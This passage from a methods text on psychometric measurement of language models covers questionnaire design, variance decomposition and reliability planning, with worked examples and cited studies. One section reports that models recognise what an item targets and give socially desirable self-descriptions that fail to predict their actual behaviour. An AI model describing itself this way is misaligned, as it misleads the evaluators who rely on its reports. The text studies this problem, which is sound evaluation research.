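Many survey items have no reverse-keyed partner. Writing one changes the content, so, as with any new wording, it may not measure the same thing as the original. Meyer and colleagues suggest instead reversing the response scale on half of the items, so that agreement is at the high end for some and the low end for others. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it. Reversing the scale on every item would not help, because the bias would still push all the answers in the same direction.

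Some questionnaires, such as the clinical inventory that Vasiliuk and colleagues used, include scales that detect inconsistent or indiscriminate answers. The researchers excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" to 96% of the statements.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Language models may give poor results on questionnaires written for humans because the questions do not suit them. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Of the 300 items, 240 used a rating scale, and about half of those were reverse-keyed. The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses.

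Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times at temperature 1. A factor analysis of the rating-scale items then produced five scales (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity) with 100 items in total.

Each row was one model's answers, averaged over its runs. Reliability was excellent by any conventional standard. Alpha ranged from 0.930 to 0.974 and adjusted split-half reliability from 0.927 to 0.995. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher.

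Alpha would probably be somewhat lower in a new set of models. The analysis kept items that correlated across these 25 models, and with so few models, unrelated items will sometimes correlate at 0.3 or 0.4 by chance. Contreras recalculated alpha from runs not used to choose the items, and it hardly changed. But those runs came from the same models, so the check rules out only chance differences between runs. Two of the scales, boldness and verbosity, also kept few reverse-scored items, which leaves them open to response bias.

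To compare the questionnaire scores with behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary user requests and collected 2,500 replies. Then 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five characteristics. On average, the models' questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Unreliable ratings can lower a correlation. When both measures contain error, the highest correlation we can expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.936 for the questionnaire and 0.62 for the models' average human ratings, so the limit is √(0.936 × 0.62), or 0.76, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded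 than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

Verbosity came closest to the expected result, with a correlation of 0.40, although the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. But even for verbosity, the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to the number of words they wrote (0.12).

On one scale, self-reported responsiveness, the correlation was higher with ratings by three other language models (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). The difference was barely significant, without correcting for the number of comparisons. An evaluator who used only AI judges would have been much more confident in that scale.

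The study's 25 models, some of them closely related, are too few to rule out a moderate correlation on any one scale, and its 20 requests may not bring out every tendency. Rating-scale items and situation items targeting the same tendency also produced unrelated scores, with an average correlation of −0.07, so the questionnaire lacked parallel-form reliability despite its high alphas.

### Why consistent answers may not predict behaviour

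Items can agree without measuring a disposition, for example because of response bias or because the model recognizes what they are about. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models four questionnaires on values and personality. They then measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. An earlier study with 681 people had established which values and traits each reply expressed.

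The models gave similar answers to questionnaire items that measured the same value or trait, but this consistency disappeared in the reply probabilities. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious, the answers to items on the same subject also became less consistent. They conclude that the original wording lets a model identify the trait and give the socially desirable answer each time.

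Reverse-keyed items can't detect this kind of consistency. If a model recognizes a questionnaire about anxiety and its training favours answers that sound calm, it will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool". Its answers will be consistent in both directions, so an evaluator using the trait-plus-bias equation will count them as a trait. The evaluator has to test the model outside the questionnaire to find out whether it shows the same tendency there.

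Song and colleagues ranked the values and traits for each model under each method. Rankings from two values questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, and rankings from two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77. Rankings from questionnaires and from reply probabilities correlated at only 0.11 to 0.31. In people, by contrast, questionnaire scores helped predict which of the same replies they would identify with.

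The probability of a fixed reply is an imperfect measure of what a model would write by itself. It also depends on the reply's length, although the gap between the two methods remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The result nevertheless agrees with Contreras's ratings of free text and Jung and colleagues' behavioural tasks. In all three studies, models answered questionnaires fairly consistently, but their answers poorly predicted what they did in ordinary use.

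## Splitting the variance among model, item, format and repetition

Retests, parallel forms and internal consistency leave different errors mixed together. An evaluator can separate these errors by having every model answer every item in every format several times, then using generalizability theory to divide the variance of the answers among the model, the item, the format, the run and their combinations.

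### The crossed equation

A design is crossed when every model answers every item in every format. Five models, 20 items, four formats and five runs per prompt give 2,000 answers. We can write the answer of model $m$ to item $i$ in format $f$ on run $r$ as

$$X_{mifr} = \mu + M_m + I_i + F_f + MI_{mi} + MF_{mf} + IF_{if} + MIF_{mif} + E_{mifr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all answers, and $M_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s average and $\mu$. The terms $I_i$ and $F_f$ are the corresponding differences for item $i$ and format $f$. The terms with two or three capital letters are interactions. For example, $MI_{mi}$ is the part of a model's answer to an item that the model's average and the item's average don't account for. $E_{mifr}$ is the difference between one run and the model's average answer to that exact prompt.

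If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total:

$$Var(X) = \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_F + \sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{MF} + \sigma^2_{IF} + \sigma^2_{MIF} + \sigma^2_E$$

The eight terms on the right are the variance components. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from an American association of testing researchers, applies the same structure to people, writing prompts and raters, with people in place of models.

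| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models give higher answers than others, averaged over all items and formats |
| Item | Some items get higher answers than others from the models as a group |
| Format | Some formats raise or lower the answers of the models as a group |
| Model × item | Models differ in which items they answer high and which they answer low |
| Model × format | A format raises some models' answers and lowers others' |
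| Item × format | A format changes the answers to some items more than others, in much the same way for every model |
| Model × item × format | Particular models change their answers to particular items in particular formats |
| Run | A model gives different answers to an identical prompt |

This equation has no interaction terms for runs because the first run of one prompt is unrelated to the first run of another. If the evaluator collects complete batches on several dates, date becomes another facet with its own interactions, since an unannounced update could change one model's answers but not the others'.

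Wording can vary in the general instruction or in the items. Five versions of the general instruction can appear with every item, so they form a crossed facet, like format. Paraphrases of an item, however, are nested within that item. The second paraphrase of the God item is unrelated to the second paraphrase of the happiness item, so an analysis should estimate paraphrase effects within items.

### Which components can carry a disposition

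On a questionnaire about a single subject, a disposition shows up mainly in the model component. A model more favourable to religion than the others should give higher answers to all the items about religion. But survey-matching scores usually draw on items about many subjects, and a model's average answer across questions on God, work and happiness means very little. Models with different values would instead differ in their pattern of high and low answers across items, which is model × item variance. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, treated this pattern as the object of measurement in a study of what models prefer for themselves.

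Model variance and model × item variance can both come from something other than a disposition. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, a tendency to agree raises a model's raw answers to every item, so it adds to the model component, while the trait adds to model × item. After the evaluator recodes the reverse items, the trait adds to the model component and the tendency to agree adds to model × item. Meyer and colleagues found that the differences between models on a personality questionnaire were mostly response bias, so an evaluator can't treat model variance as a disposition without checking how the items are keyed. Unless the study includes paraphrases, model × item variance can also come from a model's reaction to an item's wording.

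Model × format variance is usually error. Suppose one model gives higher ratings when the answer options use letters instead of numerals, and another gives lower ones. These shifts don't reflect the models' views, but they can reverse the models' ranking. As with changes of context, this variance is not error when a claim is limited to one fixed format, such as a claim about a product that always asks its questions in the same layout.

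The model × format component can be large. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate depression symptoms from 189 interviews. (He is not the Lin who wrote the workflow for psychology research.) The models answered with numerals, letters, or letters in reverse order. Model choice explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, model × format 15.8%, and stable differences between interviewees only 10.5%. The ratings were meant to measure the interviewees, so the two larger components counted as error. If someone compared the models using any one format, about a third of the variance between their average ratings (15.8 out of 45.8) would be specific to that format.

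Format can contribute little variance on its own and still interact strongly with another factor. Messing had three language models judge whether other models' replies were safe. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating, but the interaction between prompt and judge contributed 12.4%. An evaluator who averaged over the judges before comparing the prompts would have missed most of the effect of prompt wording.

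Answers that all the models share fall in the item component. If every model answers 2 to the God item and 8 to an item on the importance of work, the variance between items is large and the variance between models is 0, even if the models share a stable tendency to rate religion as unimportant. The item component also includes anything in the question that leads most respondents to a high or low answer, and researchers can't separate the two using the models' answers alone. Comparing the models with human respondents can help. If people in some country average 7 on the God item and 8 on the work item, the models match them on work and are 5 points lower on religion. A lean that all models share equally on every item is even harder to detect, because it changes only $\mu$ and adds nothing to any component.

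### A worked example

Suppose three models answer one item once in each of four formats. The answers are invented:

| Model | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

As in the ICC calculation, the mean square for models is the number of formats times the variance of the model means (6, 4 and 5), or 4 × 1 = 4. The mean square for formats is the number of models times the variance of the format means, or 3 × 0.667 = 2.

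To calculate the residuals, we predict each answer as the model mean plus the format mean minus the overall mean, then subtract that prediction from the actual answer. For model A in format 1, the predicted answer is 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 and the actual answer is 8, so the residual is +1. The residual is −1 for model A in format 2, −1 for model B in format 1 and +1 for model B in format 2. The other eight residuals are zero. The squared residuals add up to 4, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 gives a residual mean square of 0.667.

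As with the ICC, the mean square for models estimates the residual component plus four times the model component. In the same way, the mean square for formats estimates the residual component plus three times the format component. Solving for the components gives:

| Component | Calculation | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | (4 − 0.667) / 4 | 0.833 | 43% |
| Format | (2 − 0.667) / 3 | 0.444 | 23% |
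| Residual | 0.667 | 0.667 | 34% |

Because there is only one item, the 0.833 combines the model component with model × item. Model A may give high answers in general or only to this question. The residual of 0.667 combines run-to-run noise with the models' different reactions to the formats. All of it comes from formats 1 and 2, where model A drops from 8 to 5 while model B rises from 4 to 5. Those changes could be a real reaction to the layout or chance variation in a single run.

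Repeating each prompt would separate the interaction from the variance across runs. If answers to the same prompt had a variance of 0.25 across runs, the interaction would account for the remaining 0.417. Similarly, adding more items would separate the model component from model × item. The full design is calculated the same way, with more mean squares.

### Restricted maximum likelihood and missing answers

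Equating mean squares with their expected values works best when every cell of the design (one combination of model, item and format) contains the same number of answers. Refusals and unreadable replies leave gaps, and using this method can then mean discarding a lot of data. In Hung's study of eight models, 158 of 3,000 planned scores (5.3%) were missing. All were from three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so Hung had to drop those three and lost 37.5% of the design.

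Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, can use incomplete data. It finds the variance components that would make the observed answers most probable, adjusting for the fact that the overall mean and any fixed effects are also estimated. If the data are complete and no estimate is negative, REML gives the same results as the mean squares, which for the worked example are 0.833, 0.444 and 0.667. Messing fits such models with lme4, a free package for the R programming language, using a separate term for each random facet and interaction. *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) is a tutorial.

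Refusals can still bias REML estimates, which rely on the collected answers being a fair guide to the missing ones, because models tend to refuse for a reason. Claude refused 18.4% of Hung's scored prompts. On prompts that asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another, every usable answer it gave was exactly zero, so there was no pattern of preferences for any estimation method to recover.

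### Negative estimates

An estimated variance component can be negative, even though a true variance can't. If the mean square for models in the worked example had been 0.5 instead of 4, the estimated model component would have been (0.5 − 0.667)/4, or −0.04. Negative estimates tend to occur when the true component is small and the study has few models or formats.

Hung interprets a negative variance estimate as a failure to separate the component from noise. Researchers usually replace such an estimate with 0, and most REML software doesn't allow estimates below 0, so the reader sees a component of exactly 0, which looks like proof that the models don't differ. When Hung analysed each of 15 outcomes separately, the model component was negative for four of them, including the deletion of a model's weights. For that outcome, the model × format component was 0.683 and the residual 0.490, compared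 with 0.047 and 0.223 for human oversight, where the model component was a clear 0.154. Differences between models as large as those on oversight could therefore easily have gone undetected on weight deletion.

Replacing negative estimates with 0 also makes small components look larger on average. If a component's true value is 0, some estimates will fall slightly above 0 and others slightly below, and raising only the negative ones to 0 pushes the average up. An evaluator should therefore report the original value of each negative estimate.

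### Few models and related models

Three models are far too few for a precise estimate of how much models differ. In the worked example, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the model component runs from 0.1 to 39, if we assume normally distributed effects and treat the residual as known. A variance on a ten-point scale can't exceed about 20, so the upper end of this interval is almost uninformative. With 20 models and the same mean squares, the interval would be 0.4 to 2.0. Extra runs can't make up for having too few models, because they only measure the same models more precisely.

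Ecologists face this problem when they study only a few sites. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, cites a common guideline of at least five levels for a random effect, and Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, examine the imprecise variance estimates that two to eight levels can produce. Gomes found that having few levels did little harm to estimates of the fixed effects. This reassures ecologists who mainly want to estimate a treatment effect, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose main result is the variance between models.

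One alternative is to treat the models as a fixed facet, as Messing does, and report only the differences between the named models. This analysis is more useful for anyone choosing among three products. An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the named models should give an interval for each variance component. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does something similar, using a Bayesian analysis to carry the uncertainty in the components through to its reliability coefficients.

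The equation also assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, but many studies include several models from one developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more mistakes when they have the same developer or base architecture. If their attitudes are similar too, eight models from two developers provide less information than eight that each come from a different developer.

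Suppose the variance between developers is 0.6 and the variance between models from the same developer is 0.2, so the full model component is 0.8. On average, a study with four models from each of two developers would estimate this component at about 0.54, because so many of its comparisons are between models from the same developer. A study of only one developer's models would estimate it at 0.2.

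With enough developers, the evaluator can split the model term into a developer term and a term for each model within its developer. Linguists do the same for related languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model with one component for the language family and another for the individual language. With fewer developers, a more realistic option is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. When Baihan Lin did this, the ratio of model variance to variance between the interviewed people ranged from 1.9 to 6.3, compared with 2.8 in the full data. The main conclusion held, but the ratio depended heavily on which developers he included.

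Models with shared origins don't necessarily give similar answers, though. Hung tested two models built on the same Llama weights but with different further training, and their preferences over the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05. One of the two gave usable answers to 37.1% of the prompts, so noise could explain much of the difference.

### Ordinal alternatives for rating scales

The crossed equation treats the answers as ordinary numbers, so a step from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 5. The ends of a five-point scale can also create false interactions. Suppose model A's opinion is always one point more favourable than model B's. A answers 3 on an item where B answers 2, but A can only answer 5 on an item where B also answers 5. The difference between the models shrinks from 1 to 0, and this change is counted as model × item variance.

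An ordinal model avoids the problem by assuming that a continuous tendency underlies the answers and that cutpoints divide it into the available options. The evaluator estimates the cutpoints along with the variance components, so the options need not be equally spaced. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes earlier work by Choi and colleagues, who used a related approach from item response theory. They fitted a graded response model, which is designed for ordered answers, with separate item parameters for each prompt variant.

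The choice of statistical model can change the estimates of the smaller variance components. When Messing analysed right and wrong answers to a knowledge test as ordinary numbers, the prompt terms explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. When he refitted the data with a logit model, which is suited to yes-or-no outcomes, they explained 6.1%. Differences between items were by far the largest source of variance in both analyses.

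Variance shares from the two kinds of model are not directly comparable, because an ordinal model measures variance on the hidden scale and fixes the size of the noise there by convention. An ordinal model can also fail when a language model gives the same answer every time, because the data then don't limit how extreme its hidden position could be. Most survey-matching scores use the raw numbers or the shares of respondents choosing each option, so it makes sense to report the variance components of the raw answers and use an ordinal model to check whether the main conclusions depend on the spacing of the scale.

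### Individual differences in word ratings

The clearest large-scale use of this method on language models comes from ratings of single words. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open-weight models to rate 107,083 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or feminine each word is. Psychologists call such sets of ratings norms. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, for about 74.9 million ratings in total. The researchers split each rating into five parts:

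$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, $\tau_i$ is the consensus rating of the word across models, $\beta_j$ is the model's directional bias (its tendency to give high or low ratings to all words), $\iota_{ij}$ is the part of the rating specific to that model and word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. These correspond to the item, model, model × item and run components of the crossed equation, with no term for format.

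On average, consensus explained 32.1% of the variance and the word × model interaction 16.9%. Directional bias and noise made up the rest. The interaction's share varied widely between norms. It was only 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is, 22.6% for how exciting it is and 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is.

To check that the method hadn't produced these interactions, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 datasets without interactions for each norm and analysed them in the same way. False interactions in these datasets always accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance. But with about 5.4 million ratings per norm, even a trivial interaction would pass this test, so the size of the component matters more than its statistical significance.

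They also tested whether a model's deviations are consistent across norms, by predicting its word-specific deviations on the 14th norm from those on the other 13. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from other models' deviations. This is good evidence that at least part of the interaction is a lasting property of the model, because a deviation confined to one rating task could not help predict the ratings in another.

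In surveys too, repeated runs let an evaluator separate a model's own pattern of answers from noise, and models can differ consistently on particular items even when none of them generally answers higher or lower than the rest. The percentages do not carry over to surveys, because they depend on the words, the temperature and the choice of models, and because judging whether "lemon" is a feminine word differs greatly from giving an opinion about religion or democracy.

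The meaning of the model component also changes with the items. A model that rates every word as funnier than other models do has a general rating habit, so "bias" is a reasonable name for the component. On a set of items about religion, the same component would include the attitude the survey is meant to measure.

The most serious limit for survey work is that each norm had a single prompt template (two for positivity, which the researchers built from separate ratings of how positive and how negative a word is). With one format, an evaluator can estimate only these sums:

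$$\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MF} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2_{MI} + \sigma^2_{MIF}$$

The excitement scale, for example, ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", the opposite of what most readers would expect. A model that sometimes overlooked this would give high numbers to exciting words and low numbers to calm ones, and the analysis would treat these errors as the model's real ratings of the words. A second version with the scale reversed would show whether this happened.

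### When the format changes too

Hung's study gives an idea of how much a single format can hide. Five ways of asking about the same 15 outcomes included a forced choice between two outcomes, a direct request for an exchange rate and two tasks in which a model could collect points at a growing cost. After the exclusions, five models had answered every combination five times:

| Component | Share of variance |
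|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Format × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |
| Model × format × outcome | 18.6% |
| Repetition | 31.1% |

A study with only one of these formats would have combined 2.7% and 18.6% into a single model × outcome component of 21.3%. Although 87.6% of that component varies with the format, it would have looked like a substantial set of individual preferences. The table omits the model, format and model × format components because Hung standardized the scores for each model in each format, which sets all three to 0.

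Some of the apparent change with format would occur by chance, so Hung also simulated studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences. The share that seemed to depend on the format averaged 27.8% in those simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. The share in the actual data was far higher, and it stayed above 77% when Hung removed any one model or format.

Ordinary changes of layout would probably have a smaller effect. A person might have a reason to answer a forced choice and a trade-off task differently, so these prompts don't meet the standard for equivalent versions of one question. The most similar formats agreed well. Across the 15 outcomes, average scores from the two points tasks correlated at 0.86, and scores from the forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices. The forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with one of the points tasks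 and at −0.29 with the other, though Hung notes that an error in the direction of one scale could have produced the negative value. For a survey, the 87.6% is best treated as a warning about claims that go beyond one method of questioning, and it is not very precise because the study covered only five models.

### The residual of a main-effects model

Researchers often fit a shorter equation that has terms for the main effects but none for the interactions. The software reports everything left over as the residual, which therefore contains the omitted interactions as well as noise.

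Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, shows how large the difference can be. He collected 12,933 replies about 20 Central and Eastern European brands, using three models, eight languages and 15 prompts, and had a classifier score how positive each reply was. Most combinations appeared once, but he repeated three of the prompts about five times each. On those repeated replies, he could add a term for the cell, meaning one exact combination of brand, language, model and prompt:

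| Source | Main effects only, all replies | With a cell term, repeated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Model | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Brand | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Interactions | in the residual | 29.6% |
| Repetition | in the residual | 34.8% |
| Residual | 69.3% | – |

In the repeated data, nearly half of the variance equivalent to the middle column's 69.3% came from interactions. These return in every run of the same prompt, so repeating each prompt would not remove their share of the variance. The middle column alone does not separate that share from random variation.

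Treating the interactions as noise makes an average look much more precise than it is. For the repeated replies, the interactions have a variance of 0.0126 and repetition a variance of 0.0149. Averaging ten runs of one prompt shrinks only the repetition part, so the variance is 0.0126 + 0.0149/10, or about 0.014. Treating both parts as noise would give 0.0275/10, or about 0.003, roughly a fifth of the correct value.

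Żatuchin labels the residual correctly, but *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, does not. It reports a variance decomposition with separate terms for model and item, which account for 2.6% and 6.6% of the variance. It describes the remaining 91% or so as "within-cell", although that share also includes the model × item interaction.

The exact split in the brand study may not apply to other data. The classifier scored 91.9% of the replies as exactly neutral, which is a poor fit for a method that assumes normally distributed effects. The temperature was only 0.3, so repetition would probably account for more of the variance at the usual, higher settings. The repeated prompts all asked for a general description of the brand. The first version of the paper gives no confidence intervals.

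A cell term separates the interactions from repetition but not from one another. When Żatuchin tried to divide them further, brand × language came to 8.6% and brand × prompt to 0%, with 22.3% still in the cell term. He warns that the analysis did not cleanly separate brand × prompt from that remainder, so the 0% doesn't rule out an interaction between brand and prompt. Messing's equation similarly has one term for interactions the analyst left out and another for noise between runs. An evaluator can estimate the two separately only by repeating at least some of the prompts.

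## Working out how many items, formats and runs are needed

An evaluator who has estimated the variance components can use them to predict how reliable a score would be with more items, formats or runs, before paying for the extra answers. Psychometricians call this a decision study. The predictions rely on the rule that averaging over more levels of a facet shrinks every component that involves that facet and leaves the others unchanged. For example, adding runs doesn't reduce the variance from a model's reaction to a format, nor does adding formats reduce the variance from its general reaction to an item.

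### Relative and absolute reliability

Suppose a model's score is its average over $n_i$ items, each asked in $n_f$ formats with $n_r$ runs per prompt, and every model gets the same items and formats. The errors that can change the models' ranking have a variance of

$$\sigma^2_{rel} = \frac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MF}}{n_f} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MIF}}{n_i n_f} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{n_i n_f n_r}$$

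The item and format components are missing because they affect all the models equally. An item that gets high answers from every model raises all their scores by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Relative reliability, or the generalizability coefficient, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{rel}}$$

Absolute error includes the shifts that all the models share:

$$\sigma^2_{abs} = \sigma^2_{rel} + \frac{\sigma^2_I}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_F}{n_f} + \frac{\sigma^2_{IF}}{n_i n_f}$$

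Replacing $\sigma^2_{rel}$ with $\sigma^2_{abs}$ gives absolute reliability, also called the index of dependability. It can't be higher than relative reliability because its error has extra terms. The gap is sometimes small, as in an example from NCME's slides with three writing prompts and two raters. The variance between people is .25, the relative error is .09 and the absolute error is .12, so relative reliability is .25/.34, or .74, and absolute reliability is .25/.37, or .68.

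Relative reliability suits claims that compare models, such as "model A gives more religious answers than model B", while absolute reliability suits claims about a model's score, such as "its average answer to the God item is close to Slovakia's 6.4".

*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, describes absolute decisions, such as admitting someone to a school programme because of their score, as relatively uncommon. They are the norm in survey matching, because a change of prompt format can shift the models' answers but not the human average they are compared with.

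Rankings also need a stricter standard if the models didn't all get the same prompts. For example, if one model answers in letters and another in numerals, the effects of the two formats don't cancel out when the models are compared.

### A worked design

Suppose a pilot study on a single subject gives these variance components, which are invented and add up to 100: model 10, item 30, format 4, model × item 20, model × format 8, item × format 6, model × item × format 12 and run 10. The evaluator plans to use 20 items in one format with one run, and can afford ten times as many answers. The table compares spending them on runs with spending them on formats:

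| | 1 format, 1 run | 1 format, 10 runs | 10 formats, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Model × format | 8/1 = 8 | 8/1 = 8 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Model × item × format | 12/20 = 0.6 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 12/200 = 0.06 |
| Run | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/200 = 0.05 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| Relative error | 10.1 | 9.65 | 1.91 |
| Item | 30/20 = 1.5 | 30/20 = 1.5 | 30/20 = 1.5 |
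| Format | 4/1 = 4 | 4/1 = 4 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Item × format | 6/20 = 0.3 | 6/20 = 0.3 | 6/200 = 0.03 |
| Absolute error | 15.9 | 15.45 | 3.84 |
| Relative reliability | 10/20.1 = 0.50 | 10/19.65 = 0.51 | 10/11.91 = 0.84 |
| Absolute reliability | 10/25.9 = 0.39 | 10/25.45 = 0.39 | 10/13.84 = 0.72 |

Ten runs barely help because averaging over 20 items has already cut run-to-run noise to 0.5. That noise is larger than the model × format component in a single answer, but the model × format component stays at 8 after averaging because all 20 items share one format.

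More items wouldn't solve the problem either. With 200 items in one format, relative reliability is 10/18.21, or 0.55, and no number of items could raise it above 10/(10 + 8), or 0.56.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of ceiling on tests where one language model, the judge, scores other models' replies. The judge corresponds to the format here. In a study with nine judges, scores from any single judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, could not exceed a reliability of 0.60, however many questions the test contained. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

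Those figures depend heavily on which judges count as interchangeable. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated model and a duplicate of another judge. Without these three, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five.

Improving one format can also take less work than averaging over many. When Anand replaced a general scoring rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. A survey evaluator could similarly look for a clearer layout first, as long as they don't choose it for giving the most convenient answers.

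### Working backwards from a target

The formulas also give the number of formats needed to reach a target reliability. A common target is 0.80, which in the worked design requires a relative error of at most 2.5, since 10/(10 + 2.5) = 0.80. With 20 items and one run, the relative error is 1 + 9.1/$n_f$. Six formats give a reliability of 0.799, just below the target, and seven give 0.81.

Absolute reliability cannot reach 0.80 with 20 items, because the item and model × item components together contribute (30 + 20)/20 = 2.5, which is all the error variance allowed, and format effects add more. With 40 items, 11 formats would be enough.

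These calculations are only as good as the estimate of the model component, which is often poor when a study covers few models. If the true value in the worked design were 5 instead of 10, ten formats would give a relative reliability of 0.72 instead of 0.84. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two models that the design can detect at the 95% level:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_{rel}}$$

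This formula doesn't include the model component. In the study of judges, the confidence interval for the detectable difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100%. In the worked design, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 8.8 points with one format and 3.8 with ten. For comparison, the standard deviation of the models' true scores is √10, or about 3.2 points.

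### If the 20 items are the whole subject

So far, the 20 items have stood for all the questions someone could have asked about the subject. An evaluator may instead treat them as fixed and make claims about these 20 alone. A model's particular reactions to the items are then part of what the score measures. The model × item contribution of 1 moves from the error to the true variance, which becomes 10 + 1 = 11:

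| | True variance | Relative error | Relative reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 format, 1 run | 11 | 8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 9.1 | 11/20.1 = 0.55 |
| 10 formats, 1 run | 11 | 0.8 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.91 | 11/11.91 = 0.92 |

The denominators are still 20.1 and 11.91 because the answers haven't changed. Reliability with ten formats rises from 0.84 to 0.92 only because the claim is narrower. The 0.84 applies to the models' attitudes to religion, as far as questions like these can measure them, while the 0.92 applies only to their average answer to these 20 questions. A different set of 20 might rank the models differently.

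The narrower claim is often the right one for survey matching, since the human respondents answered the same items. Making it also removes the item component from the absolute error. Absolute reliability is then 11/24.4, or 0.45, with one format and 11/12.34, or 0.89, with ten. But these figures don't support describing the models as religious or secular in general. Huebner, Skar and Huang's *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* gives a tutorial on designs with a fixed facet.

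### Planning for a pattern of answers

For a questionnaire on many unrelated subjects, where the models' patterns of answers matter more than their averages, the model × item component is the true variance. The reliability of the pattern is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{MI}}{\sigma^2_{MI} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MIF}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_E}{n_f n_r}}$$

Model × format variance doesn't affect the reliability of a model's pattern of answers across items, because it shifts all of the model's answers by the same amount. The number of items doesn't affect it either, because each new item adds its own error as well as information.

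With the invented components, one format and one run give 20/42, or 0.48. Ten runs give 20/33, or 0.61, and ten formats give 20/22.2, or 0.90. Repetition helps more than it did for the average score because the errors on different items no longer average out.

Hung made this projection for models' preferences over 15 outcomes. One format and one run gave a reliability of 0.05. The actual design, with five formats and five runs, gave 0.35. Doubling the formats would raise that to 0.52, while doubling the runs, which requires just as many answers, would raise it only to 0.38. Reaching 0.80 with five runs would take about 38 formats.

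A survey that varied only its layout would probably need far fewer, because Hung's formats differed in much more than layout.

Items differ widely in reliability, which the overall figure does not show. With the same five formats and five runs, reliability was 0.89 for the models' answers about human oversight and 0 for four of the 15 outcomes. Only three outcomes reached 0.70. An evaluator who wants to interpret single items should therefore make a separate projection for each.

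### Depression ratings with relative and absolute reliability far apart

Baihan Lin's depression study shows how much the two coefficients can differ in real data. Each of 11 models rated interviewees on eight symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 24. The object of measurement is the interviewees rather than the models.

Lin used five wordings, three formats and two versions of the transcript (the interviewee's words alone and the whole conversation). Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats with one version of the transcript gave a relative reliability of .82 and an absolute reliability of .53. Absolute reliability for a single configuration was .11.

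Averaging over both versions of the transcript as well makes little difference, and Lin reports more combinations for that case:

| Ratings averaged over | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording, one format | .37 | .11 |
| One model, all wordings and formats | .49 | .17 |
| All models, one wording, one format | .73 | .32 |
| All models, wordings and formats | .85 | .55 |

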